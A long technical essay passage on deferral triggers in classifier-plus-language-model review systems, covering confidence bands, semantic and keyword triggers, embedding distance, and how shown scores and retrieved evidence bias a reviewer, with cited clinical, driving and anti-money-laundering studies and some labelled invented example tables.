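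The paper's breakdown of the remaining errors doesn't fit these results. An accuracy of 0.958 leaves 21 errors, but the breakdown has 36, the number you get by treating the F1 of 0.928 as an accuracy. It says both models were wrong on 19 of those sentences, but choosing perfectly between the two models would leave only 16 errors. The paper also reports that 73% of the trigger's predicted BioBERT errors were real, and that GPT-5-nano was right on 89% of the sentences it received. If both figures described these 35 sentences, the review would have removed about 22 errors instead of five. The accuracies in the table are consistent with one another and are the better guide.

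In the second task, ClinicalBERT reads hospital discharge summaries and classifies a treatment's outcome as effective, adverse or neutral. It made 15 errors on 279 test cases, GPT-5-nano made 9, and L2D-Clinical made 4 while sending 47 cases to review. A confidence threshold of 0.95 sent 73 cases to review and had a slightly lower F1 (0.971 against 0.980). However, the labels came from language models. Kondadadi and Ortega kept a case only if GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 agreed on its outcome, which removed 16% of the candidates and probably many of the ambiguous ones. A domain expert confirmed all 139 labels in a sample, but this doesn't correct for the removed cases. The selection favours a language-model reviewer, especially one from the same family as GPT-5.2.

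Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, had the most influence on the trigger, with a coefficient of +0.82 in the first task and +0.91 in the second (positive values favour review). The coefficients were −0.71 and −0.68 for margin, −0.54 and −0.47 for top probability, and +0.23 and +0.31 for the logarithm of text length. These weights are only a rough guide. The first task has two labels, so margin and top probability are identical once standardised, and the regression the paper describes should have given them equal weights.

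Explicit keywords were a sign that the system should trust the classifier. Causal wording such as "caused by" had a coefficient of −0.38 in the first task, and "discontinued" had −0.44 in the second. ClinicalBERT was right on 96% of sentences with phrases such as "adverse reaction", barely above its overall 94.6%. Hedged language was harder for the classifiers. BioBERT missed a sentence that GPT-5-nano caught, in which stomach discomfort "may be related" to a drug. In L2D-Clinical, a keyword only adjusts the estimated chance of an error, whereas a keyword trigger calls the reviewer regardless of the score.

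### Predicting an error is not predicting a correction

L2D-Clinical learns when the classifier is wrong, but a call helps only if the reviewer is also right. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a second model can do badly on many of the cases where the first has low confidence. Their first model recognised all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and their second had trained on dogs and only a few other images. A confidence trigger sent the second model difficult pictures of all kinds, including many on which it was worse than the first. A trigger trained on the difference between the models learned to send it pictures of dogs. In another experiement, they gave random labels to some categories. Confidence was low on those categories, so the confidence trigger used its calls on cases where neither model could do better than guess.

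Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, measured how well a small language model's low confidence predicts that a larger model will correct it. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.705 for topic classification and 0.612 for reading comprehension. For knowledge and reasoning questions it was 0.510, hardly better than chance. For two of the three families, sending the larger model the half of those questions on which the smaller model was least confident was no better than sending a random half.

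An identity that Bouchard proved in May 2026 explains why. For one classifier and one reviewer it is

average gain over random selection = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the classifier and the reviewer over all cases. A₁ is the AUROC of the confidence score for separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the reviewer's answers. The average covers every share of cases sent to review, from none to all.

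Suppose both components are right on 80% of cases and A₁ is 0.80. If the score is unrelated to the reviewer's errors, A₂ is 0.50 and the trigger beats random selection by 4.8 points. If many of the same cases are hard for the reviewer and A₂ is 0.70, the advantage falls to 1.6 points, and it disappears when A₂ reaches 0.80. A higher A₁ therefore helps only if the score measures more than how hard a case is for both components. In Bouchard's simulations, where A₁ was always 0.90, the advantage over random selection ranged from 3.2 to 5.7 points without shared difficulty and from −1.8 to 2.0 points with it.

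Cascades still worked with real scores, whose A₁ ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. Bouchard used eight language models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark and the score. Allowing three to five models did not improve results further in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. This evidence gives a designer with one reviewer little reason to add a second. However, Bouchard's models all read the same question, and a later reviewer with new information might do better.

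Bouchard also compared the two training targets for triggers that read the text of the question and answer. Training on the difference between the models instead of the first model's correctness raised the gain by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and barely changed it on the fifth. But the trained triggers did not consistently beat the untrained scores. Trained triggers can also overfit, and Jitkrittum and colleagues saw this even with a very small neural network.

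A trigger can estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right before calling it. Warren and Dras trained an 86-million-parameter model to predict from a question how reliable LLaMA-2 70B's answer would be. They combined this prediction with internal signals from the smaller LLaMA and trained the trigger to find questions that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. This trigger sent only 9% to 18% of questions to the large model and matched the accuracy of a top-probability trigger that sent 20%. On yes-or-no questions, however, adding the prediction about the large model did not improve on the small model's signals alone.

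### Choosing the band

The band should cover the scores at which the reviewer does better than the classifier by enough to pay for the calls. A designer can find them as follows:

1. Run both the classifier and the reviewer on every validation case, including those where the classifier is confident.
2. Group the cases by confidence.
3. Count the corrected and introduced errors in each group, and weight them if some errors cost more than others.
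4. Start with the least confident group and widen the band for as long as the next group's net gain is worth more than its calls.
5. Test the band on cases that played no part in choosing it.

Here are invented results for 5,000 validation cases.

| Top probability | Cases | Classifier right | Reviewer right | Corrected errors | Introduced errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 200 | 54% | 75% | 66 | 24 | +42 |
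| 0.60 to 0.70 | 300 | 65% | 76% | 69 | 36 | +33 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 400 | 76% | 78% | 56 | 48 | +8 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 800 | 86% | 81% | 56 | 96 | −40 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 3,300 | 96% | 83% | 66 | 495 | −429 |

The band should include everything below 0.70 and nothing above 0.80. Between 0.70 and 0.80, it takes 50 calls to remove one net error, so review is worthwhile only if a call costs less than 2% of what an error costs. The net gain of 8 errors removed may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 10 (roughly the square root of the total number of errors corrected and introduced). The designer would need about 2,600 cases in this group for a true gain of two percentage points to be two standard errors above zero. Until then, the cheaper choice is to review only cases below 0.70.

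Bouchard proves a general version of the stopping rule. With several thresholds and a fixed budget, the cases at each threshold should have the same ratio of expected gain to expected cost. Otherwise, moving some calls from one threshold to another would raise accuracy at the same cost.

When missed cases and false alarms are not equally harmful, positive and negative decisions need separate tables, and the band may then be lopsided. For example, the sepsis system's band of 0.5 to 0.75 extends further above its old threshold of 0.6 than below it.

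Running the reviewer on every validation case costs more at first but lets the designer test any threshold without new calls. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) did this for 2,100 decisions in educational assessment, then tested every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on the results. To save money, it chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. One small model, Gemini Lite, gave confidence values in such a narrow range that no threshold met this condition.

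A designer also needs a rule for when no threshold works. In that situation, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses GPT-6 to review the decision model Jev, sends everything to GPT-6. That is reasonable when the reviewer is much stronger than the model it reviews. When the classifier is specialised and the reviewer is general-purpose, the default should usually be to send nothing.

There is no standard width for the confidence band. On three datasets, the best thresholds that Udayagiri and colleagues found sent 19%, 41% and 59% of lines to the language model. On the third dataset, the hybrid's advantage over the language model alone could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), simple programs judged pairs of answers and passed uncertain pairs to a language model. Most hybrids with smaller language models were most accurate when they passed on 32% to 42% of pairs,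 and less accurate when they passed on more.

### When the data change

A band chosen on validation data is reliable only while new cases resemble that data. Suppose a hospital replaces a laboratory analyser, and patients who would have scored 0.65 now score 0.75. If the band ends at 0.70, these patients bypass the reviewer even though the classifier is still right about only 65% of them. The system shows no sign of a fault, and calls to the reviewer fall. The coverage guarantee of a conformal set would not hold here either, because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

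A change in the mix of cases can also put more of them in the band. In the invented table, 10% of cases score below 0.70. If a new clinic begins to supply a quarter of all cases and half of its cases fall in the band, the reviewer's workload doubles to 20% of all cases. The reviewer may also be untested on the new clinic's cases.

Hossen and colleagues set one threshold to send half of all questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu to a larger model. In the worst of nine settings, it sent 30 percentage points more of one language than of another. A separate threshold for each language removed the gap, and in seven of the settings the change in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. A system that serves distinct groups can therefore often use a separate band for each. It should at least record how many cases from each group reach the reviewer.

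### Confident errors

A confidence trigger never sends the classifier's confident errors to the reviewer. In the invented table, the classifier makes 132 errors with a top probability above 0.90, and the reviewer would correct 66 of them if it saw them. But widening the band to include these cases would also introduce 495 new errors.

The number of confident errors depends on the task. On the knowledge and reasoning questions that Hossen and colleagues used, the small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the questions in their most confident fifth. These were very small models on a test far too hard for them, and the larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones only moderately on six of their panels (AUROC 0.57 to 0.70). On learners' essays the AUROC was 0.49, so low confidence did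 not indicate an error. The language models repeated most of Jev's most confident errors, as the previous section showed.

Where errors overlap that much, review would rarely help even if the trigger could find them. But in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 repeated only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on one benchmark.

Finding confident errors requires information that the score does not contain. Sandoval and Topcu found that their classifiers often gave confident "safe" verdicts to the harmful exchanges they missed, so the scores were little help in finding these errors. Error predictors that used the classifier's internal activations caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of them than predictors that used only its score. A commercial service may not provide access to those activations. The alternative is to look for signs of a likely error in the case itself.

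## Triggering on the meaning of a text or scene

Suppose a hospital ward runs a classifier on each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and a high score means the patient is probably deteriorating. One patient's oxygen sensor slips off, so the oxygen reading falls to 62%, the score rises to 0.97 and the alarm sounds. The patient is fine, and a nurse has just typed "oxygen sensor detached" into the notes.

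Even a perfectly calibrated classifier misclassifies about 3% of patients with this score, and the information that identifies them may be in the notes rather than the vital signs. A confidence trigger won't send this case to the reviewer, but a semantic trigger can, because it responds to a mention of a detached sensor regardless of the score.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in cars. Teslas reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The object detector identified the traffic lights and stop signs correctly, and could do so with high confidence. Elhafsi and colleagues call such cases semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of familiar things that mislead the whole system even though each component works.

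In a driving simulator test, the language model text-davinci-003 caught 92% of semantic anomalies, while a monitor based on the object detector's own uncertainty caught 30%. The language model also had a higher false alarm rate (22% against 7%). For ordinary detection errors, such as a misclassified object, the uncertainty monitor caught 80% and the language model 9%, with similar false alarm rates. A semantic trigger should therefore supplement a confidence trigger rather than replace it.

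### Keyword lists

A keyword list takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can read it to see why a case went to review. Its errors are also easy to predict. These are invented notes for a trigger on the word "detached".

| Note | Triggers a review? | Should it? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oxygen sensor detached" | Yes | Yes | |
| "Clip has come off her finger" | No | Yes | Different wording |
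| "Sensor checked, not detached" | Yes | No | Negation |
| "Sensor detached last night, replaced" | Yes | No | History |
| Yesterday's "sensor detached", pasted into today's note | Yes | No | Copied text |
| "Call me if the sensor becomes detached" | Yes | No | Mentioned but not meant |
| "Detached retina, 2019" | Yes | No | Another sense of the word |

Adding synonyms reduces misses but usually adds false triggers. Rules that skip a keyword after "not" help with simple negation but not with old or copied text, so one copied sentence can trigger a review every day until someone deletes it.

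Keywords do badly when designers use them to guess how hard a case is. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested signals for predicting whether a small language model would answer a question correctly, so that only the other questions needed a larger model. One signal was a keyword-based classifier that sorted questions into factual, real-time and creative. It performed at or below chance for all three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), according to a footnote that gives no figures. Both question sets were factual, so sorting by type had little chance of separating easy questions from hard ones. The result is a good reason not to use topic words to measure difficulty, but it is weak evidence about phrases that name a specific fault, such as "sensor detached". Even specific phrases can mislead a designer. In L2D-Clinical, wording such as "caused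 by" was a reason to trust the classifier.

### Distance from familiar cases

A designer who can't list the cues in advance can look for cases that are unlike the familiar ones. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar inputs get similar lists. The system stores the embeddings of cases it has handled well and compares each new case with them, usually by cosine similarity:

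similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and the similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity to the nearest stored case is below a threshold, the system calls the reviewer. The designer can set the threshold so that, for example, only 5% of familiar cases go to review. The search adds little delay; a comparable one in Nguyen's tests took about 70 milliseconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) used such a trigger to call a slower language model, which could dismiss the anomaly as harmless.

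This method measures unfamiliarity, so it can miss semantic anomalies, which consist of familiar things. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, tested it on the simulated driving scenes from Elhafsi and colleagues. One version compared small patches of each image with patches from normal scenes. A second compared whole objects and ignored very small detections. The table gives the share of anomalous frames each method caught, with GPT-4o for comparison.

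| Method | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object on road | All anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 4% | 37% | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Whole objects | 17% | 54% | 37% | 44% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 62% | 33% | 3% |

The patch method flagged a larger share of normal frames than of anomalous ones, so calling the reviewer at random would have worked better. It did best on strange objects such as elephants and robots, which were absent from the normal scenes. It almost never caught the billboard, because billboards also appeared in normal scenes. In one scene with traffic lights on a truck, it flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck that it had not seen before. Its false alarms included patches of vegetation and unusual buildings. Comparing whole objects worked clearly better, but still missed five in six billboard frames.

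Text embeddings have particular trouble with negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated as very dissimilar and added a negated copy of the first sentence to each pair. Averaged across the embedding models, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases, which might be reasonable because a sentence and its negation share a topic. But the negation was still closer in 52% of cases when people had rated the two original sentences as roughly equivalent in meaning. A trigger that looks for notes close to "the sensor is detached" will therefore also pick up "the sensor is not detached".

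Language models also embed raw measurements poorly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tried the method on a robotic crane and found that a small language model gave poorly separated embeddings for the crane's numerical readings, so joint speeds first had to be translated into phrases such as "very slow" and "fast".

### A small trained classifier

Embeddings contain some information about negation, although similarity scores make poor use of it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moves its embedding in a fairly consistent direction in models that embed both images and text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved text embeddings through further training on examples of negation and hedging. A small classifier trained on labelled notes can use this information to learn that "not detached" needs no review.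 With enough examples, it might also learn to ignore old events and copied text. Once the embedding is available, the classifier can run in under a millisecond, so most of the work is in labelling the notes.

The classifier typically misses cues that were absent from its training data and triggers falsely on harmless notes that resemble the training examples of a cue. Nguyen trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of 1,000 exam questions to predict whether a small model would answer correctly. Its average AUROC was 0.662 on new questions from the same exam collection but 0.546 on trivia, close to guessing. The small model's own confidence in the words of its answer scored 0.681 and 0.782, respectively. The regression had apparently learned which topics were hard in the exam collection, which helped little on trivia. More examples would probably not have helped, since performance levelled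 off after 250 to 500.

Training gives much better results when new cases closely resemble the old ones. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, to recognise anomalies in real driving photographs. Sensitivity rose from 48% to 91% and accuracy from 55% to 94%, at 0.08 seconds per image. However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, which can overstate a model's accuracy. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on generated driving videos. It was 94% accurate on new variants of scenarios it had trained on, but at most 74% accurate on unfamiliar groups of scenes. The same method had reached 82% without fine-tuning. Designers should therefore test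 a trained trigger on kinds of cue that were not in its training data.

### A language model that screens every case

A language model can read the whole note, so it has a chance of distinguishing a sensor that is off now from one that was off last night. But using one for screening means calling it on every case, which makes sense only if it is much cheaper than the reviewer, and cheap models can be very poor at screening.

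In a 2023 test by Elhafsi and colleagues, an object detector turned a camera image into a list of objects twice a second, and text-davinci-003 judged whether anything in the list might confuse the car. The model caught 46 of 50 anomalies (92%), but it also flagged 46% of observations on ordinary drives past working traffic lights. The scoring made the detection rate look better than it was, because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the model flagged any observation while it was in view, but counted false alarms observation by observation. A monitor that flagged observations at random, at the test's overall false alarm rate of 22%, would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The language model was doing more than guessing, though, because when it received correct lists of objects, it caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. Most of the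 errors had come from the object detector, which sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard.

Later models can look at the image directly. Brusnicki and colleagues showed 32 of them real driving photographs and asked only whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-5 caught 77% of anomalies and took 29 seconds per image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% in 25 seconds. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, caught 90% of anomalies instead of 62% when it was asked to describe the street, signs, moving objects and weather before giving a verdict, but this took five calls per image.

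Small models sometimes give nearly the same answer to everything. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on frames from mostly simulated videos of social dangers, such as a child running away from a parent. When they asked whether the scene contained any dangerous or unusual situation, the model answered yes for all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones. A trigger like this sends every case to the reviewer, so screening only adds work. When they asked what the car should do, the model reported an anomaly in 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal ones. The wording of the question changed the number of alarms, but none of the four questions tested separated the two kinds of frame.

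A language model can also alert too rarely. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) gave 2,211 simulated collision clips to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which rarely raised an alert before the crash. A model trained for the task raised one in 89% of clips. Every clip ended in a collision, so the test doesn't measure how often the trained model would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Compressing a model can change its main failure from false alarms to missed hazards. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B on clips from a hazard perception test for learner drivers. At about half a second per decision, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal scenes. A version compressed to four bits per weight caught only 7 hazards, yet its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because most scenes were normal and it rarely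 flagged anything. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the model must not be the only safety layer until it catches at least 90% of hazards.

Agreement between models is also poor. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave four open models the same description of a car with cyclists pictured on its back. The models' confidence that the scene was anomalous ranged from 5% to 90%. The study had only 12 scenes, all anomalous, and the object detector had already received phrases describing each anomaly, so the results don't show how accurate the models are. But they do show that a threshold chosen for one model can't be carried over to another.

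Someone also has to decide what the screening model should look for. *OLED* (2026), a study of robot monitoring, warns that questions generated directly from a robot's instructions can overlook legitimate intermediate states. For example, a robot told to put a pen in a box must first hold the pen outside the box, and a monitor that checks only whether the pen is in the box would raise a false alarm.

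### When one cue counts twice

The cue that triggers a review can also influence the verdict. In the ward patient's case, the word "detached" triggers the review, and the reviewer then cancels the alarm because of the same word. The suspicious note and the reviewer's verdict therefore amount to one reason to doubt the alarm, though they appear to be two.

The earlier odds calculation shows the size of the mistake. Suppose an alarm has a calibrated score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that it is right, and "detached" is five times as common in the notes for false alarms as for real ones. The cue reduces the odds to 19/5 = 3.8, or a 79% chance that the alarm is right. If the reviewer contradicts the alarm and its verdicts normally have a likelihood ratio of 5.7, the odds fall to 0.67 and the chance to 40%, so the system cancels the alarm. But a reviewer that reacts mainly to the word will contradict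 real alarms almost as often as false ones whenever the word is present. Its likelihood ratio in those cases might be only 1.5, which would leave the odds at 2.5 and the chance at 72%. The alarm should then stand if both kinds of error are equally bad. The designer therefore needs to measure the reviewer's likelihood ratio separately for cases that contain the cue.

Part of the remedy is to get the reviewer's judgment before showing it the evidence that might sway it. Adejumo and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, which was first shown the opening of a driving video and judged what the car should do. It then received a description of what the car did and compared the two. This caught 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the whole video at once, but the share of right actions it accepted fell from 93% to 88%. The improvement can't be attributed to hiding the outcome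 alone, because the two-step version also received data on the car's motion and an explicit rule for comparing actions. It was also slow, taking a median of 47 seconds per clip in a closely related run.

In the same study, InternVL3.5-38B named the right action in 22 of 72 clips when given only the opening and in 39 when given the whole clip, including what the car did. Qwen3.8-27B got 31 right from the opening and 30 from the whole clip. InternVL may have been copying the car's action, although the longer clip also gave it a better view of the scene.

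Semantic triggers have another structural weakness, which is that the person who wrote the text may have an interest in the decision.

### Choosing which cues to keep

A cue shows that a case is unusual, but the classifier may still have decided it correctly. For example, a car that drives past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard is behaving correctly. A cue is useful only if the classifier is wrong more often when the cue is present, and this may not be true even of a cue that looks sensible.

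In a second experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and text-davinci-003 flagged 216 of the 250 scenes as likely to confuse the robot. The model mostly agreed with people, who would have flagged all 250. The robot failed in 113 of the 216 flagged scenes (52%) and in 23 of the 34 others (68%). When the added objects did not resemble the blocks or bowls, the robot failed in 44% of flagged scenes and 46% of the rest. The flags therefore gave no useful warning of failure, probably because the robot often failed for reasons unrelated to the added object.

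To test a cue, a designer needs past cases with known outcomes, both with and without the cue. The comparison should cover only decisions that the confidence trigger would not flag, since a cue that appears mostly in uncertain cases adds little. Here are invented results for 2,000 ward alarms that scored above 0.90, 160 of which were false.

| Cue in the notes | Alarms with cue | False alarms among them | False alarm rate with cue | Rate without cue |
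|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Detached" or "came off" | 60 | 27 | 45% | 7% |
| The same, excluding negated and old mentions | 30 | 25 | 83% | 7% |
| "Sensor" | 500 | 42 | 8% | 8% |
| "Restless" | 12 | 2 | 17% | 8% |

"Sensor" should be dropped from the trigger, because it would cause 500 reviews without finding false alarms at a higher rate than chance. The designer can't yet judge "restless". Even if the word had no connection with false alarms, 12 alarms would include two or more false ones about a quarter of the time, so it should stay out of the trigger until there are more cases. "Detached" is worth keeping, and excluding negated and old mentions halves the number of reviews but misses two false alarms.

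## What to show the language model, and what it does with the numbers

Once a trigger sends a case to the reviewer, someone has to decide what to put in the prompt. For the ward patient whose oxygen sensor slipped off, the prompt could include the vital signs, the alarm's score of 0.97, the readings that raised the score, the nurse's notes, the ward's guidance on sensor faults, and earlier alarms and their outcomes.

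| Input | What it can add | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | Everything the classifier received | Irrelevant values sway the verdict |
| Summary | Attention to what matters | Gaps look like normal findings |
| Classifier's label or score | What the classifier learned from its training data | Deference to the classifier |
| Feature attributions | The classifier's reasons | They largely give away its label |
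| Retrieved documents | Facts the classifier lacked | Trust in a false or irrelevant document |
| Similar past cases | How findings relate to outcomes | Copying the outcome of a case that only looks similar |

### Raw measurements or a summary

Unlike a classifier, a general-purpose language model hasn't learned from thousands of cases how much weight each measurement deserves, and irrelevant details can change its answer. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports 44,000 simulations in which language models scored patients' risk of hospitalisation. Adding clinically insignificant details changed the scores in nearly all settings, and a few such details had about as much effect as many. So it isn't safe to give the reviewer every field in the record and expect it to ignore the useless ones.

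A summary avoids this problem, but its designer has to choose how to write a missing value. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this choice on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard risk calculators. In the better design, a language model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code worked out whether the unknown findings could change the decision. When the system treated undocumented findings as normal, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 91.2%, and it rated 8.5% of patients as less urgent than they were. A summary for a reviewer should therefore list which measurements are missing.

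If the numbers are enough to decide the case, the language model need not judge them. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a language model turns notes about a child with suspected appendicitis into structured fields. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, then calculates the risk, and the language model reports it without reviewing or overriding it.

### A second opinion on the same numbers

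*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) gave a language model much the same table of patient data that a classifier used to predict acute kidney injury. The data included diagnosis codes, vital signs and laboratory results. The classifier was XGBoost, trained on 8,000 hospital admissions. The language model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model far less capable than those of late 2026. The test covered 300 patients, about half of whom had kidney injury.

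| What Qwen received | Accuracy | F1 | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 49.0% | 0.000 | 0.856 |
| Patient data and XGBoost's attributions | 52.0% | 0.133 | 0.856 |
| Patient data and four labelled examples | 68.3% | 0.596 | 0.937 |
| Patient data, attributions and examples | 75.3% | 0.722 | 0.939 |
| *XGBoost, for comparison* | 82.3% | 0.795 | |

Given only the patient data, Qwen did no better than chance. Its F1 score was zero, which means it correctly identified no cases of kidney injury, so it must have answered no for almost everyone.

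A feature attribution is the amount by which one input raised or lowered the classifier's score for a patient. Dasula and colleagues calculated attributions with SHAP, the usual method, and showed Qwen the five largest. Qwen repeated them faithfully when it listed its own reasons, but its accuracy rose by only 3 points. The four examples helped much more, probably because they showed how the findings relate to the outcome. Attributions became useful once Qwen also had the examples. Some of that gain may come from copying, because five signed attributions often reveal which label the classifier chose. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that Qwen still performed worse than XGBoost, which is evidence against simple copying.

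Qwen could still help if it did better than XGBoost where XGBoost was unsure. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, are for Qwen with examples but no attributions.

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost right | Qwen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 35 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 160 | 117 | 118 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 105 | 104 | 68 |

The counts don't support the paper's conclusion that Qwen "adds genuine value" where XGBoost is uncertain. Letting Qwen decide the 35 least certain cases would have added seven errors, and in the middle band Qwen got only one more patient right than XGBoost did. Across all 300 patients, only Qwen was right on 9 and only XGBoost on 51, so even a perfect trigger for switching to Qwen could have raised accuracy by just 3 percentage points. The confidence trigger that the researchers tried didn't raise it at all.

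A stronger language model would probably do better than Qwen, but it would face the same difficulty. XGBoost had learned from 8,000 labelled admissions, while the reviewer had the same measurements and only four examples and general medical knowledge to interpret them with. A review is seldom worth having unless it brings evidence that the classifier lacked.

### Retrieved documents and past cases

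Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering, and most alerts are false. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared ways of deciding which alerts deserve investigation. Its main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity.

| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 |
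|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Tabular classifier | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Classifier using the network of transactions | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The language model was worse than both classifiers until it received retrieved evidence, which included customer profiles, the bank's policies, the reasons for the alert, related transactions and similar past cases. The counterfactual checks altered or removed a fact and tested whether the decision and its explanation changed accordingly.

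The result fits the rule about new evidence, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. All the main data were synthetic. One set contained 20,000 alerts sampled from a statistical model of a real bank's records, and the other came from a simulator. The researchers also wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes, which were probably tidier than an investigator's. They describe the language models by size and cost but don't name them.

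The language model also had more information than the tabular classifier, which received only totals and similar statistics for each alert. Nobody knows how well the tabular classifier would have done with the customer profile as an extra input. The language model's lead over the network classifier was only 0.02, with no estimate of the uncertainty. The counterfactual checks could use a scoring model trained on labelled alerts, so the last 0.04 of improvement may not be due to the language model.

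A reviewer can also cite a document that had no influence on its verdict. Torres and colleagues removed a critical piece of cited evidence and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its decision. The version with retrieval alone scored 0.57 out of 1 on this test, and adding counterfactual checks raised the score to 0.76.

Two of the four past cases used as examples in the kidney study were positive, the same proportion as among the test patients. On a ward where one patient in ten develops kidney injury, the same examples could make the condition look far too common. The store of past cases must exclude the case under review and anything written after its outcome. Torres and colleagues indexed only training cases for this reason.

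### What a shown score does

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines anchoring as an irrelevant number pulling a later judgment towards itself. A classifier's score is relevant, so a reviewer that sees it should give it some weight. But the reviewer may give it too much weight or stop examining the case.

Early models could be very easy to mislead. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) took 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had diagnosed correctly from images alone and added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. Accuracy could not have risen, because the model had got every case right before, but this can't explain so large a fall.

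Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the effect across twelve models and eight subjects. They describe it with an equation for the odds of the supplied answer against another answer:

log odds after = w × log odds before + push from the supplied answer

A rational reviewer would have w = 1, meaning it gives its own earlier judgment full weight. On arithmetic questions, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model measured. Suppose a reviewer alone would favour the right label by 9 to 1, and the classifier's choice of a wrong label should multiply the odds of that label by 5. A rational reviewer would still favour the right label by 9/5, or 1.8 to 1. With w = 0.4, the 9 shrinks to 9^0.4 = 2.4, and the reviewer favours the wrong label by about 2 to 1.

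A supplied wrong answer was most persuasive when the model was already prone to that error. Showing the classifier's label is therefore likely to do most harm on errors shared by the two systems, where an independent reviewer was already least useful. Being able to spot a wrong answer doesn't offer much protection. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the supplied answers that they had correctly rejected when asked separately. The same evidence could also help a weak model and harm a strong one, so a designer who replaces the reviewer has to retest the prompt.

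### Reassurance is more dangerous than alarm

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models from four Chinese companies look for security flaws in code, with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, some falsely claimed that a safety check was present, and others falsely claimed that one was missing.

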